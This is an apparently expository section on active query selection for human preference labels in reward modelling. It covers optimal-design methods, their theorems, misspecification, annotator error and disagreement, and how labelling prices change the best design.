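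Finding the batch with the largest determinant is too slow, so the method uses an approximation. It starts from the set of all candidates, calculates how fast the determinant would change as each pair's weight was reduced slightly, and keeps the pairs with the largest effect. This ranks the pairs by w(z) zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the summed information of all the candidates. Each pair's score doesn't depend on which other pairs are selected, so the method can select near-duplicates that the determinant would penalise. The basic version also leaves out labels from earlier rounds, which a second version includes.

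#### Confidence widths

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, query the pair whose estimated margin is most uncertain. They measure this uncertainty with the weighted information from earlier labels, but they don't apply the weight to the candidate pair's own label. In the example, this rule would request about 1,700 labels for the five-unit code pair before its first label for an everyday pair, because answers to the code pair are nearly unanimous and each one reduces the uncertainty very little.

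That behaviour suits their goal of limiting the worst error on any pair in the pool, but it is a poor fit for the FIR because everyday questions make up nine tenths of the target in this example.

The practical version drops the weight to save computation. It also computes all the widths at the start of a batch and selects the pairs with the largest widths, so this batch too may contain near-duplicates.

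#### Randomised exploration

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies a more general problem in which people compare whole sequences of actions, such as a robot's two attempts at a task. The algorithm has to learn behaviour that produces useful comparisons, but searching all possible behaviours for the most uncertain margin is computationally intractable.

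The method draws reward weights at random from a normal distribution whose spread reflects the current uncertainty, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Different draws produce different behaviour where the reward is still uncertain. From each batch of pairs collected, a greedy algorithm uses the unweighted determinant to choose which ones people should label. It stops once the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would give, which often takes fewer labels than there are pairs.

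### What their theorems guarantee

The theorems for these methods bound different kinds of error. In the table, n is the number of labels, and κ is one divided by the smallest weight that any allowed pair and parameter can produce. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | What the theorem bounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, for pairs | Largest squared error in any margin in the pool | d²/n |
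| Scheid and colleagues | Largest loss of reward on any prompt from picking the wrong response | d/√n |
| Das and colleagues | The same loss | d√(κ/n) |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Total loss of reward over n rounds of training | √(κd³n) |

The first two rates agree after taking the square root of the first, which is for squared error. Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the rate d/√n in the worst case. Their rate does not include κ because they limit margins to 2, which keeps κ below 10. κ is about 150 if margins can reach 5 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

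Schlaginhaufen and colleagues separately prove that, for a version of their algorithm without the design step, the final policy's loss of reward shrinks as √(κd³/n). This is worse than the rate of Das and colleagues by a factor of √d, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues attribute to the random draws.

Mukherjee and colleagues also bound the expected number of pairs that the fitted model puts in the wrong order. Each pair with margin Δ adds exp(d − Δ²n/(16Cd)) to the bound, where n is the number of labels and C is an unspecified constant. This term shrinks exponentially as n grows, but it stays above 1 until n reaches 16Cd²/Δ². With fewer labels, the term doesn't constrain the probability of an error on that pair, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

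Zhao and Jun (2026) note in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that Kveton and colleagues' guarantee concerns the worst-case error in the logit, also called the margin. Shen and colleagues support their method with experiments but give no theorem about the number of labels it needs.

The theorems of Das et al. and Schlaginhaufen et al. have one advantage over the variance theorem because their confidence regions remain valid despite the bias that arises when earlier labels determine later queries.

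#### What carries over to the FIR

As noted earlier, a D-optimal design has an FIR of at most d for any target within the pool. With pairwise preferences, this limit holds if the design uses the weights at the true parameter. For an unweighted design, the limit is multiplied by the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which gives 2.4d if margins stay below 2 and 38d if they can reach 5.

Random sampling from the target already achieves d, so none of these limits shows that a determinant-based design needs fewer labels than random sampling to reach a given average log-loss. The limits are useful to a developer who must avoid a large error on a rare question.

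Das and colleagues' proof that random sampling can fail depends on the same distinction. In their construction, all but one of N prompts have the same feature difference, and the remaining prompt has a different one. With far fewer than N labels, a random sample will almost certainly miss the unusual prompt, and the fitted model then ranks the wrong response higher for that prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the loss of reward on that prompt is 9.2.

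They count this as failure because they measure the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the excess log-loss in the same example is below 0.002. Whether random sampling has failed therefore depends on how much one prompt in 10,000 matters. It might matter a great deal if that prompt is a request for a drug dosage, in which case the developer should give such prompts more weight in p.

#### How many labels the theorems need

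The finite-sample theorems require far more labels than developers buy. Scheid and colleagues assume at least d² labels, which is 17 million for a model with 4,096 features. Under their assumptions, the loss of reward on a prompt cannot exceed 2, but their upper bound falls below 2 only after nearly 70 billion labels. The upper bound is also about 18,000 times their lower bound, before counting the logarithmic factor. The two bounds depend on d and n in the same way, which is useful for theory but doesn't help developers set a labeling budget.

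One finite-sample result applies to the FIR itself. Zhao and Jun restate a theorem that Jun and colleagues proved in 2021, and use it to develop a design aimed at getting the sign of each margin right. For queries fixed in advance, with high probability, the error in the margin of a pair z is at most

2.4 · √(zᵀ I_q⁻¹ z / n) · √L

where L is a logarithmic term. This bound uses the weighted information matrix and has no factor of κ. Squaring it, multiplying by w(z) and averaging over the target gives 5.8 · L · FIR/n, provided that L grows slightly to cover all the target pairs at once. Up to a logarithm and a constant, then, a lower FIR does guarantee smaller errors at a finite sample size.

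But the theorem applies only if no single query has too much influence on the fit. Because the weight never exceeds ¼, this condition requires at least 459d² labels, where d is the number of features. A model with 20 features would need about 184,000 labels, and one with 4,096 would need 7.7 billion. For linear heads on current language models, a developer still has to rely on the large-sample approximation, without a theorem that establishes how accurate it is.

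### Reward models with every layer trained

The information formula also holds for nonlinear rewards. If the developer trains every layer, the score of a label is (y − σ(m)) g, where g is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards with respect to all the parameters. The Fisher information from one comparison is then σ(1 − σ) g gᵀ, which is exact under the Bradley–Terry model.

Using the formula to choose queries requires further approximations. Unlike z in a linear model, g changes with the parameters, so a design that looks efficient before training may not be efficient afterwards. Last-layer methods also discard most of g, so they miss any uncertainty in the lower layers.

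Liu and colleagues make this point about optimal designs for preference data in general. The designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are when the reward comes from a deep network. The guarantees in the table above all assume a linear reward, so they do not cover this case.

Some newer work drops the assumption that rewards are linear. *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) describes it as a restrictive assumption of existing methods, and instead uses the language model being trained as the reward model for choosing queries, so that the selection reflects what that model has yet to learn.

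## When people's labels do not follow the model

The results so far depend on assumption A3, which Sourati and colleagues call model faithfulness. Under this assumption, some parameter θ0 reproduces the annotators' choice probabilities on every comparison.

Annotators can disagree without violating A3. If a share P of annotators prefers response A, two annotators picked at random agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², which is about 80% when P is 0.89. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 response pairs. The Bradley–Terry model would produce the same figure if every pair had a margin of about 2. A3 fails when answers vary with something the features leave out, such as the wording of a request, or when no single set of rewards can explain the preference shares across different comparisons.

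### What happens when annotators answer twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

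These rates are also compatible with the Bradley–Terry model. Under the model, a person picks A 71% of the time at a margin of 0.9 and 85% of the time at a margin of 1.7. If each choice is independent, the person repeats the previous choice 59% of the time at the smaller margin and 74% of the time at the larger one.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to reconcile with A3. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one annotator scored two nearly identical items. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed that much in 240 of 673 cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded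 request for the same thing.

Both datasets contain ratings, and an annotator whose scores drift may still choose consistently between two responses. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency was not symmetric noise. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, pooling everyone's answers gives a different standard of harm from keeping only the consistent annotators.

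Better instructions can reduce disagreement between annotators. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three annotators judge each item, and rewriting the instructions raised the rate of non-disagreement on preferences from 0.63 to 0.75. Developers also discard contested pairs, as *Omni-Reward* (2025) did with 15% of its samples.

Discarding contested pairs can break A3 even if every annotator follows the model. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A and the developer keeps a pair only when all three of its annotators agree. All three choose A with probability 0.216 and B with probability 0.064, so 77% of the remaining labels favour A. This filter exactly triples the log-odds on every pair. The reward model still ranks the responses in the same order, but it becomes far too confident.

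### Where the estimate goes when no parameter fits

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong. For preference labels, the limit is the parameter whose predictions have the lowest average excess log-loss against the annotators' true choice probabilities. The average is over queries drawn from q, so the limit depends on q, and we write it as θ_q.

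The variance changes too. In large samples

√n (θ̂ − θ_q) → N(0, H⁻¹ J H⁻¹)

where H is the average curvature of the log-loss over the queries and J is the average outer product of the score with itself, both at θ_q. Statisticians call H⁻¹JH⁻¹ the sandwich variance. If the model is correct, H and J both equal I_q and the sandwich reduces to I_q⁻¹, which is the cancellation that the proof of the variance theorem used.

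In a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, H has the same formula as the Fisher information. It is the average of σ(1 − σ) z zᵀ, where σ is the predicted probability. The labels affect H only through the parameter estimate. J is the average of [P(1 − P) + (P − σ)²] z zᵀ, where P is the true share of annotators who prefer the first response, so it depends on how people answer.

The excess log-loss on the target therefore has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The second is the excess log-loss of θ_q itself, which stays the same however many labels the developer buys. The FIR omits the second part, and it approximates the first only under the assumption that H and J are equal.

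*Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, by Bach, shows that θ_q generally differs from the value that random sampling from the target would approach. Bach identifies two exceptions, a correct model and a fit that weights each label by p/q, the ratio of the example's probability under the target to its probability under the queries. In Bach's simulations of two-class and three-class problems with up to 100 labels, three common selection rules, including uncertainty sampling, did worse than random sampling and converged to the wrong estimate.

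The wrong limit can even reverse a preference. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that direct preference optimization fits the true rewards as closely as the language model allows, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. The paper's example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a one-parameter model that can only express rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third, the fit matches their true difference of 1 by setting α to about 1. The model then predicts that 88% of people prefer the first response to the second, when the true figure is 27%. The trained policy also earns a lower average reward than the starting policy. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, α is negative and the second response correctly ranks first.

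Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model without error. The failure therefore comes entirely from limits on what the language model can represent, and a reward model with too few features can fail in the same way.

### An error that more labels do not remove

Suppose that the target distribution is the pool itself and that one parameter, θ, measures how much people value detail. In half of the pool's pairs, one response is two units more detailed than the other (z = 2), and in the other half it is one unit more detailed (z = 1). Annotators prefer the more detailed response 90% of the time in two-unit pairs but only 60% of the time in one-unit pairs, perhaps because they often overlook a small difference.

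No value of θ fits both shares. A share of 90% at z = 2 requires θ = 1.10, and a share of 60% at z = 1 requires θ = 0.41. At either value, a label on a two-unit pair carries more information than a label on a one-unit pair (0.36 units compared with 0.19 at θ = 1.10). With a single parameter, minimising the FIR means putting every query on the more informative pairs, so the developer labels only two-unit pairs.

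The estimate then converges to 1.10. The model is exactly right about two-unit pairs and predicts 75% on one-unit pairs, where the truth is 60%. Its excess log-loss there is

0.6 log(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.25) = 0.054

in natural-log units, or nats. Averaged over the pool, the lasting error is 0.027.

With random sampling the estimate converges to 0.86. The model then predicts 85% and 70%, so it is slightly wrong about both kinds of pair, and the average error is 0.018. No value of θ gives a lower average error on this pool. So 0.018 of the 0.027 comes from the model's form, and the other 0.009 comes from the choice of queries.

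The FIR of the two-unit design is 0.76 at its own estimate, so the design should need 24% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same excess log-loss. With 1,000 labels, FIR/(2n) predicts an excess log-loss of 0.00038 for the two-unit design and 0.00050 for random sampling, a difference of 0.00012. But the two-unit design's lasting error is higher than that of random sampling, by almost 80 times this difference.

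The developer would also find the misspecification hard to notice. White proposed tests for misspecification that use properties of the information matrix, and one sign of it is a difference between H and J. With random queries, H is 0.36 and J is 0.31, so a large enough sample would reveal the problem. With two-unit queries, both are 0.36, and the model fits all the collected labels as well as a correct model would.

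### Why a larger network may not help

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, give the strongest recent support for the FIR. They prove that if the model is correct and there are enough labels, the excess log-loss of maximum likelihood is at most proportional to FIR/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. No other estimator can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. They also argue that the assumption of a correct model is becoming more realistic, because modern models are so expressive that some setting of their parameters nearly matches the truth.

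A larger network can help when the problem is missing features. For example, it might learn to tell a real court case from an invented one. But it does not remove the restrictions that the Bradley–Terry model imposes on the choice probabilities.

If three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, are each one unit more detailed than the next, then by the shares in the example, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C. The first two shares require margins of 0.41 each. Margins add up, so the margin between A and C has to be 0.81, which corresponds to 69%. No reward function can produce all three shares, however large the network that computes it.

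Differences in annotators' values can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A developer who labels only the first two pairs will predict that 80% prefer A to C, but only 33% do.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that avoid these restrictions by learning preference probabilities directly, without assuming that each response has a reward. The information formula in the previous section does not apply to these methods, so the developer would need to derive a new one.

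### Careless answers

Annotators also make mistakes unrelated to their preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some comparisons carefully and labels the rest at random. Half the random labels match the careful answer, so an annotator who is careless on 40% of comparisons gives the wrong label on 20%. The paper cites several datasets with noise above that level.

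If annotators reverse their answer with probability ε, the observed probability of a label for A is

P = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(m)

where m is the margin. The derivative of P with respect to m is (1 − 2ε)σ′, with σ′ short for σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). The Fisher information about a probability is 1/(P(1 − P)), as in the survey of 20 annotators, so the weight of a comparison becomes

(1 − 2ε)² σ′² / (P(1 − P))

Without errors this is σ(1 − σ), the weight in the earlier formula.

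| Error rate | Weight of a tie | Weight at margin 2 | Weight at margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.0066 |
| 1% | 0.240 | 0.096 | 0.0026 |
| 10% | 0.160 | 0.045 | 0.0003 |
| 20% | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.040 | 0.008 | below 0.0001 |

How label errors affect the choice of queries depends on which pairs they occur on. If annotators make mistakes at the same rate on every pair, close pairs become even more informative relative to other pairs. With a 30% error rate, a tie gives five times as much information as a pair at margin 2, up from 2.4 times without errors. Obvious pairs lose the largest share of their information. At margin 5, a 1% error rate removes 60% of it.

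If the mistakes are concentrated on close pairs, the ranking can reverse. A tie with 30% random errors has a weight of 0.04, less than the 0.105 of an error-free pair at margin 2. The two weights are equal when the error rate on ties is about 18%. A developer who ignores the errors would still give the tie a weight of 0.25 and query it first. The developer could not detect the errors from the tie's labels, because they split evenly with or without errors.

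The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give a rough idea of how much this matters. If people have fixed preferences and change their answers only by mistake, the repeat rates of 58.6% on "slightly better" pairs and 73.9% on "much better" pairs imply error rates of 29% and 15%. With those error rates, a tie would have a weight of 0.043 and a pair at margin 2 a weight of 0.029. The tie's advantage shrinks but does not disappear, because people also made mistakes on the clearer pairs.

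Some developers avoid close pairs anyway. The Memory-Aware team dropped the "slightly better" judgments and tested its models on the 291 clear ones. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) selected prompts for which a reward model predicted clear winners among the responses. They found that training on the top 10% of prompts beat training on all of them, which they attribute to the size of the training updates, not to human error. A reward model supplied the preferences in most of their experiments. The exception used labels from the UltraFeedback dataset, which they describe as human and Liu, Shi and Sun describe as largely AI-generated.

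Ignoring the errors also biases the fit. With a 10% error rate, a developer who fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates a margin of 2 as 1.4 and a margin of 5 as 2.1, while estimates of margins near zero shrink by only a fifth. A reward model fitted to close pairs therefore has a larger scale than one fitted to obvious pairs, so θ_q again depends on the queries.

### Errors and minorities can look the same

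Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 30% of annotators have the opposite taste to the other 70%. The share that prefers A is then 0.7σ(m) + 0.3(1 − σ(m)), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4σ(m). Random errors in 30% of labels give the same formula, so if each annotator labels only one pair, no amount of data can distinguish errors from disagreement.

If labelers disagree because their tastes differ, a developer who corrects for errors would recover the majority's taste and treat the minority's answers as mistakes. Fitting the ordinary model would produce a weaker version of the majority's taste, which may suit neither group.

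Several labels from the same person can distinguish carelessness from a minority preference. Careless annotators contradict themselves from one clear pair to the next, while members of a minority consistently prefer the response that most people reject. Ghafouri and colleagues object to modeling every inconsistency as noise by adding a few parameters, because some answers reflect no preference and others depend on wording that the model should not learn. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on.

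### What the remedies cost

#### Importance weighting

The standard correction multiplies each label's log-loss by the importance weight p/q. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that these weights are the best choice in large samples when the model is wrong. When the model is correct, it is best to use no weights, and in moderate samples the best weighting lies between the two.

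The weighted estimate converges to the same value as an estimate from random samples of the target. But rare queries get large weights, so a few labels can dominate the fit. The table shows this effect in the example of one-unit and two-unit pairs.

| Share of one-unit queries | Lasting error without weights | Lasting error with weights | Labels needed with weights, per 100 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
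| 0% | 0.027 | weights undefined | – |
| 10% | 0.024 | 0.018 | 235 |
| 16% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 163 |
| 50% (random sampling) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 100 |

The last column compares the random part of the error, using the sandwich variance. Weighting can't correct the design the FIR recommends, because that design collects no one-unit labels to weight. For the other designs, weighting removes the avoidable error but requires more labels than random sampling. The best weighted design puts 45% of its queries on one-unit pairs and needs only 1% fewer labels than random sampling, so in this example protecting against a wrong model removes nearly all the benefit of choosing queries.

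Bach's algorithm limits the variance that importance weighting adds by restricting how much the weights can vary and by searching for a compromise between full weights and none. In the simulations, it did better than random sampling, and choosing queries for an unweighted fit did better than choosing them for a fully weighted one. Removing all of the bias is therefore not always worth the extra variance.

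#### Random queries

With 1,000 labels in its second batch, the algorithm of Chaudhuri and colleagues draws 32% of its queries at random, so 16% of the queries in the example would be one-unit pairs. Without weights, this mixture removes about half of the avoidable error. It also keeps every importance weight below 3.2, because each example's probability under the queries is at least 32% of its probability under the target. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood requires such a limit.

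Using random queries to check the fit takes fewer labels. In the example, a model fitted to many labels on two-unit pairs predicts 75% on one-unit pairs, but the true share is 60%. A test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference four times out of five with about 70 labels on one-unit pairs. Half the pool consists of such pairs, so about 140 random queries would supply them. A developer who finds a mismatch can add a feature or change the model, whereas weighting keeps the same features and model.

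A real reward model can be wrong in many more ways, and a small random sample would miss a mismatch that affects only one prompt in a thousand. Such a mismatch would also have little effect on average log-loss, so its importance depends on which prompts it affects.

#### Repeated labels

Asking several people about the same pair shows how much they disagree, and asking one person twice shows how consistent that person is. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose monitoring annotators by their consistency, because an expert's answer is a poor benchmark when people can legitimately differ. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of items to limit the cost.

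Repeated labels are less useful if the developer reduces them to a majority vote. When two responses are tied and labels have a 30% error rate, three labels carry 0.12 units of information about the margin if the model uses them separately, and 0.09 if it uses only the majority answer. The vote also exaggerates preferences. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the majority in a group of three will prefer A about 65% of the time.

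More labels on the same pairs cannot show how people answer on other pairs. In the example, a thousand people could label each two-unit pair without changing the 75% prediction for one-unit pairs.

#### Models of annotators and groups

Developers can also model the differences between annotators. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common version in which each annotator has a reliability β, and the probability of preferring A is σ(βm). A label on a tie carries β² times the usual information about the margin m, so an annotator with a β of one half provides a quarter as much. The developer can choose the annotator and the comparison together, and the next section discusses how much to pay a more reliable annotator. But a single β per person implies that someone who is careful about poetry is equally careful about code, so some newer models let β vary with the type of prompt.

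Unlike reliability, a separate reward model for each group captures differences in taste, but it multiplies the number of parameters. With random sampling and a correct model, the expected excess log-loss for five groups with 4,096 features each would be about 0.10 after 100,000 labels, compared with 0.02 for a single reward model. Models that share most of their parameters between groups need fewer labels, but they require another assumption about what the groups have in common. The developer also has to know the groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent annotators were, so a questionnaire may not help much in screening out inconsistent annotators.

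Liu, Shi and Sun point out that before choosing a richer model, a developer has to decide whose preferences to estimate. The reward model could describe the average annotator, a particular group, each individual or a compromise between groups. The target distribution p then has to cover people as well as comparisons. If 30% of annotators but half of all users prefer short answers, the annotators' average preference would be the wrong target even if it were estimated perfectly.

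## When some labels cost more than others

Under the variance theorem, the error in large samples is proportional to FIR/n, where n is the number of labels, whatever each label costs. Work on preference data usually measures labelling effort by the number of labels too. Zhao and Jun, for example, aim to minimise the number of queries. But a developer's budget is in money or annotator hours, and comparing two legal memos uses more of it than comparing two short chat replies.

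### Adding prices to the criterion

Suppose that a label on comparison type i costs c_i and carries information I_i, and that the developer buys n_i of them. The total information is M = Σ n_i I_i. The average variance of the log-likelihood ratio is then about tr(M⁻¹ I_p), so with a budget of B the developer should

minimise tr(M⁻¹ I_p) subject to Σ c_i n_i ≤ B

If every label costs the same, minimising the variance for a fixed budget B is the same as minimising the FIR. If prices differ, the budget buys about B/c̄ labels, where c̄ is the average price of a query, and the variance is FIR × c̄/B. A design with a low FIR can therefore be a poor choice if its queries are expensive.

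When each type has its own parameter, the information per label cancels as before and the variance is Σ p_i/n_i. One more unit of money spent on type i lowers it by p_i/(c_i n_i²). At the best design this amount is the same for every type, which gives

n_i ∝ √(p_i/c_i)

and a variance of (Σ √(p_i c_i))²/B.

In the earlier example, nine in ten questions are everyday ones and one in ten is about code. If an everyday label costs 1 and a code label costs 9, the design that minimises the FIR has an average price of 3 per label, because it puts a quarter of its queries on code. Its FIR is 1.6, so its variance with a budget of B is 4.8/B. Random sampling has a higher FIR of 2 but an average price of only 1.8, so its variance is 3.6/B. The FIR-optimal design therefore needs a third more money than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. A budget of 1,800 buys 900 everyday labels and 100 code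 labels under random sampling, but 450 and 150 under the FIR-optimal design.

No design does better than random sampling at these prices, because √(0.9/1) is nine times √(0.1/9). The table shows the results at other prices.

| Price of a code label | Best share of code queries | Variance × B, best design | Variance × B, random sampling | Variance × B, lowest FIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
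| 3 | 16% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 10% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 36 | 5% | 8.1 | 9.0 | 15.6 |

Once a code label costs more than three times as much as an everyday one, minimising the FIR is worse than choosing at random. The developer doesn't need to know prices exactly to avoid this. Someone who believed a code label cost 4.5 when it really cost 9 would get a variance only 3% above the best possible.

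If a single parameter governs both types of label, the developer should buy only the type that gives the most information per unit of money. In the earlier single-parameter example, a code label carried 0.25 units of information and an everyday label 0.05, so code labels are the better buy until they cost five times as much as everyday labels. Existing algorithms can account for prices with a small change: the developer divides each comparison's information by its price, and the algorithm then chooses shares of the budget instead of shares of the labels.

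### What a comparison costs

Estimates for one human comparison run from ten cents to more than a hundred dollars. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 for each of Skywork's labels, which take between 10 seconds and 5 minutes of work. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, a rough figure that covers only labour. It divides the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by the number of samples the project produced. Simpler judgements cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents each.

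Expert comparisons cost far more than everyday ones. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to compare AI-written legal documents, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. They value lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour for those at large firms and $125 for those recruited through a data company. A median comparison would therefore cost $32 or $4, although many of the lawyers worked for free. In *GDPval* (2025), experts took over an hour on average to compare pieces of professional work, so each label would cost more than $125 at $125 an hour. A nine-to-one price ratio between expert and everyday comparisons is therefore not extreme.

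Annotators also differ in speed on the same task. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read two stories of about 500 words and rated them on six dimensions. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest annotator and 418 for the slowest, so at equal hourly pay the slowest annotator's labels would cost almost four times as much as the fastest's. The fastest was a professional reader, and leaving out that person's ratings changed the overall win rates by no more than 1.9 percentage points.

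Much of the time spent labeling a pair goes to reading. CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked needed 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than for the choice alone. The Bradley–Terry information matrix includes only the final choice, so it omits any information from the marks. To decide whether to spend the extra 36 seconds on marks or on more comparisons, a developer needs a model of the information the marks contain.

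### Whether close or long comparisons take longer

If people take longer over close comparisons, the pairs with the largest weight in the information matrix also cost the most to label. Psychologists have a standard model of this, the drift-diffusion model, which Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) apply to preference labels in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Evidence drifts towards the better response at a speed v, the difference in utility, with random fluctuations. The person chooses response A when the evidence reaches +b and response B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a margin m of 2bv.

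The model also predicts the average decision time. The evidence ends at b·tanh(bv) on average, which equals the speed v multiplied by the average time, so the average time is b·tanh(bv)/v. A decision takes 76% as long at a margin of 2 as it does at a tie, and 39% as long at a margin of 5.

Counting decision time reduces the advantage of close pairs but does not remove it. For the same feature difference, a tie carries 2.4 times as much information as a pair with a margin of 2, and 1.8 times as much per minute of decision time. If all pairs differ in a single feature, information per label is highest at a margin of 2.4, and information per minute is highest at 3.0. Reading takes time whatever the margin, so the real effect of decision time should be smaller.

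Data from actual annotators give the prediction little support so far. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to treat quick choices as strong preferences. They used MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowdworkers, and compared times only within the same annotator and for texts of similar length. The models predicted held-out preferences with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 72.2% when the researchers assigned the strengths at random. The recorded times included time spent answering extra questions about each pair, which may have hidden the effect. Echenique and colleagues tested their own method on simulated data and on choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, not on chatbot responses.

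Length and complexity probably affect the price more than closeness does. In the drift-diffusion model, a tie takes only 2.5 times as long as a pair with a margin of 5, whereas the tasks described above took from 10 seconds to over an hour. A developer can also measure length before buying a label, but not the margin, which the label is supposed to help estimate.

But a quick answer to a long comparison may be less useful than it seems. Yang and colleagues suggest that their lawyers may have saved time with shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. The researchers reversed which document was longer in 300 follow-up comparisons, and estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. This need not be a mistake, since longer legal documents may really be better. If it is a mistake, each label still counts in full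 in the information matrix, and buying more labels trains the reward model to score longer documents higher.

### Choosing the annotator as well as the question

The price also depends on who answers, so it makes sense to choose the annotator and the comparison together. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Liu, Shi and Sun, does this with the previous section's model of annotator reliability, β, which it allows to vary with the topic. One label then carries

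β² σ(βm)(1 − σ(βm)) z zᵀ

For each possible combination of comparison and annotator, the algorithm adds this matrix to the information collected so far. It queries the combination that gives the largest determinant, refits the reward model and repeats. The budget is a number of labels, so a lawyer's label counts the same as anyone else's, even if it costs more. A developer could account for prices by dividing the gain in the log-determinant, or the fall in tr(M⁻¹ I_p), by the price of the label.

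Because of the factor β², an annotator who is twice as reliable is worth up to four times the price on a tie. A lawyer who charges $4 per comparison is therefore good value for close legal comparisons if they are twice as reliable as a crowdworker who charges $1.30. A lawyer who charges $32 would have to be about five times as reliable.

On clear pairs, a more reliable annotator can be less informative. At a margin of 2, a label has a weight of 0.105 if the annotator's β is 1 and 0.071 if it is 2. The second annotator picks the better response 98% of the time, so the answer is easy to predict, while the frequency of the first annotator's occasional mistakes indicates how large the margin is. Liu, Shi and Sun prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative, and conclude that developers should not use only lawyers for legal questions.

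That advice depends on laypeople differing from lawyers only in random error. If laypeople consistently prefer a confident answer that cites an invented case, their labels bias the estimate, as other systematic disagreements do. The developer also has to know β. In an experiment on the PRISM ratings, Liu, Shi and Sun estimate β for 14 groups of annotators and 22 topics, and set it to 1 for every group on the first topic. Setting it for one group would be enough to fix the scale. Setting it for the other 13 as well assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic.

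In their main simulation, with 1,000 labels, 20 annotators and five features, the algorithm had an average estimation error of 1.25 when it chose both the comparison and the annotator. The error was 1.48 when it chose only the comparison, 2.16 when it chose only the annotator and 3.30 when it chose neither. So when all labels cost the same, choosing the comparison reduced the error more than choosing the annotator. The method still performed well when the researchers overstated the annotators' reliabilities by random amounts, but they did not test understatements.

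### Batches and delays

If an algorithm waited for each answer before choosing the next query, only one annotator could work at a time. At two minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take 139 days of nonstop work. Developers therefore send queries in batches, which Zhao and Jun call the more realistic setting for large-scale labelling.

Greedy selection can still avoid near-duplicates within a batch, because under the Bradley–Terry model the information in a label does not depend on the answer. But the parameter estimate goes out of date, which matters most early on, when each new label changes the estimate a lot.

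The batch version of dual active learning instead scores every combination once and sends out the top 50 or 100, so it may choose several that provide the same information. In the simulation, the error rose from 1.25 with single queries to 1.35 with batches of 100, but remained far below the error from random choice.

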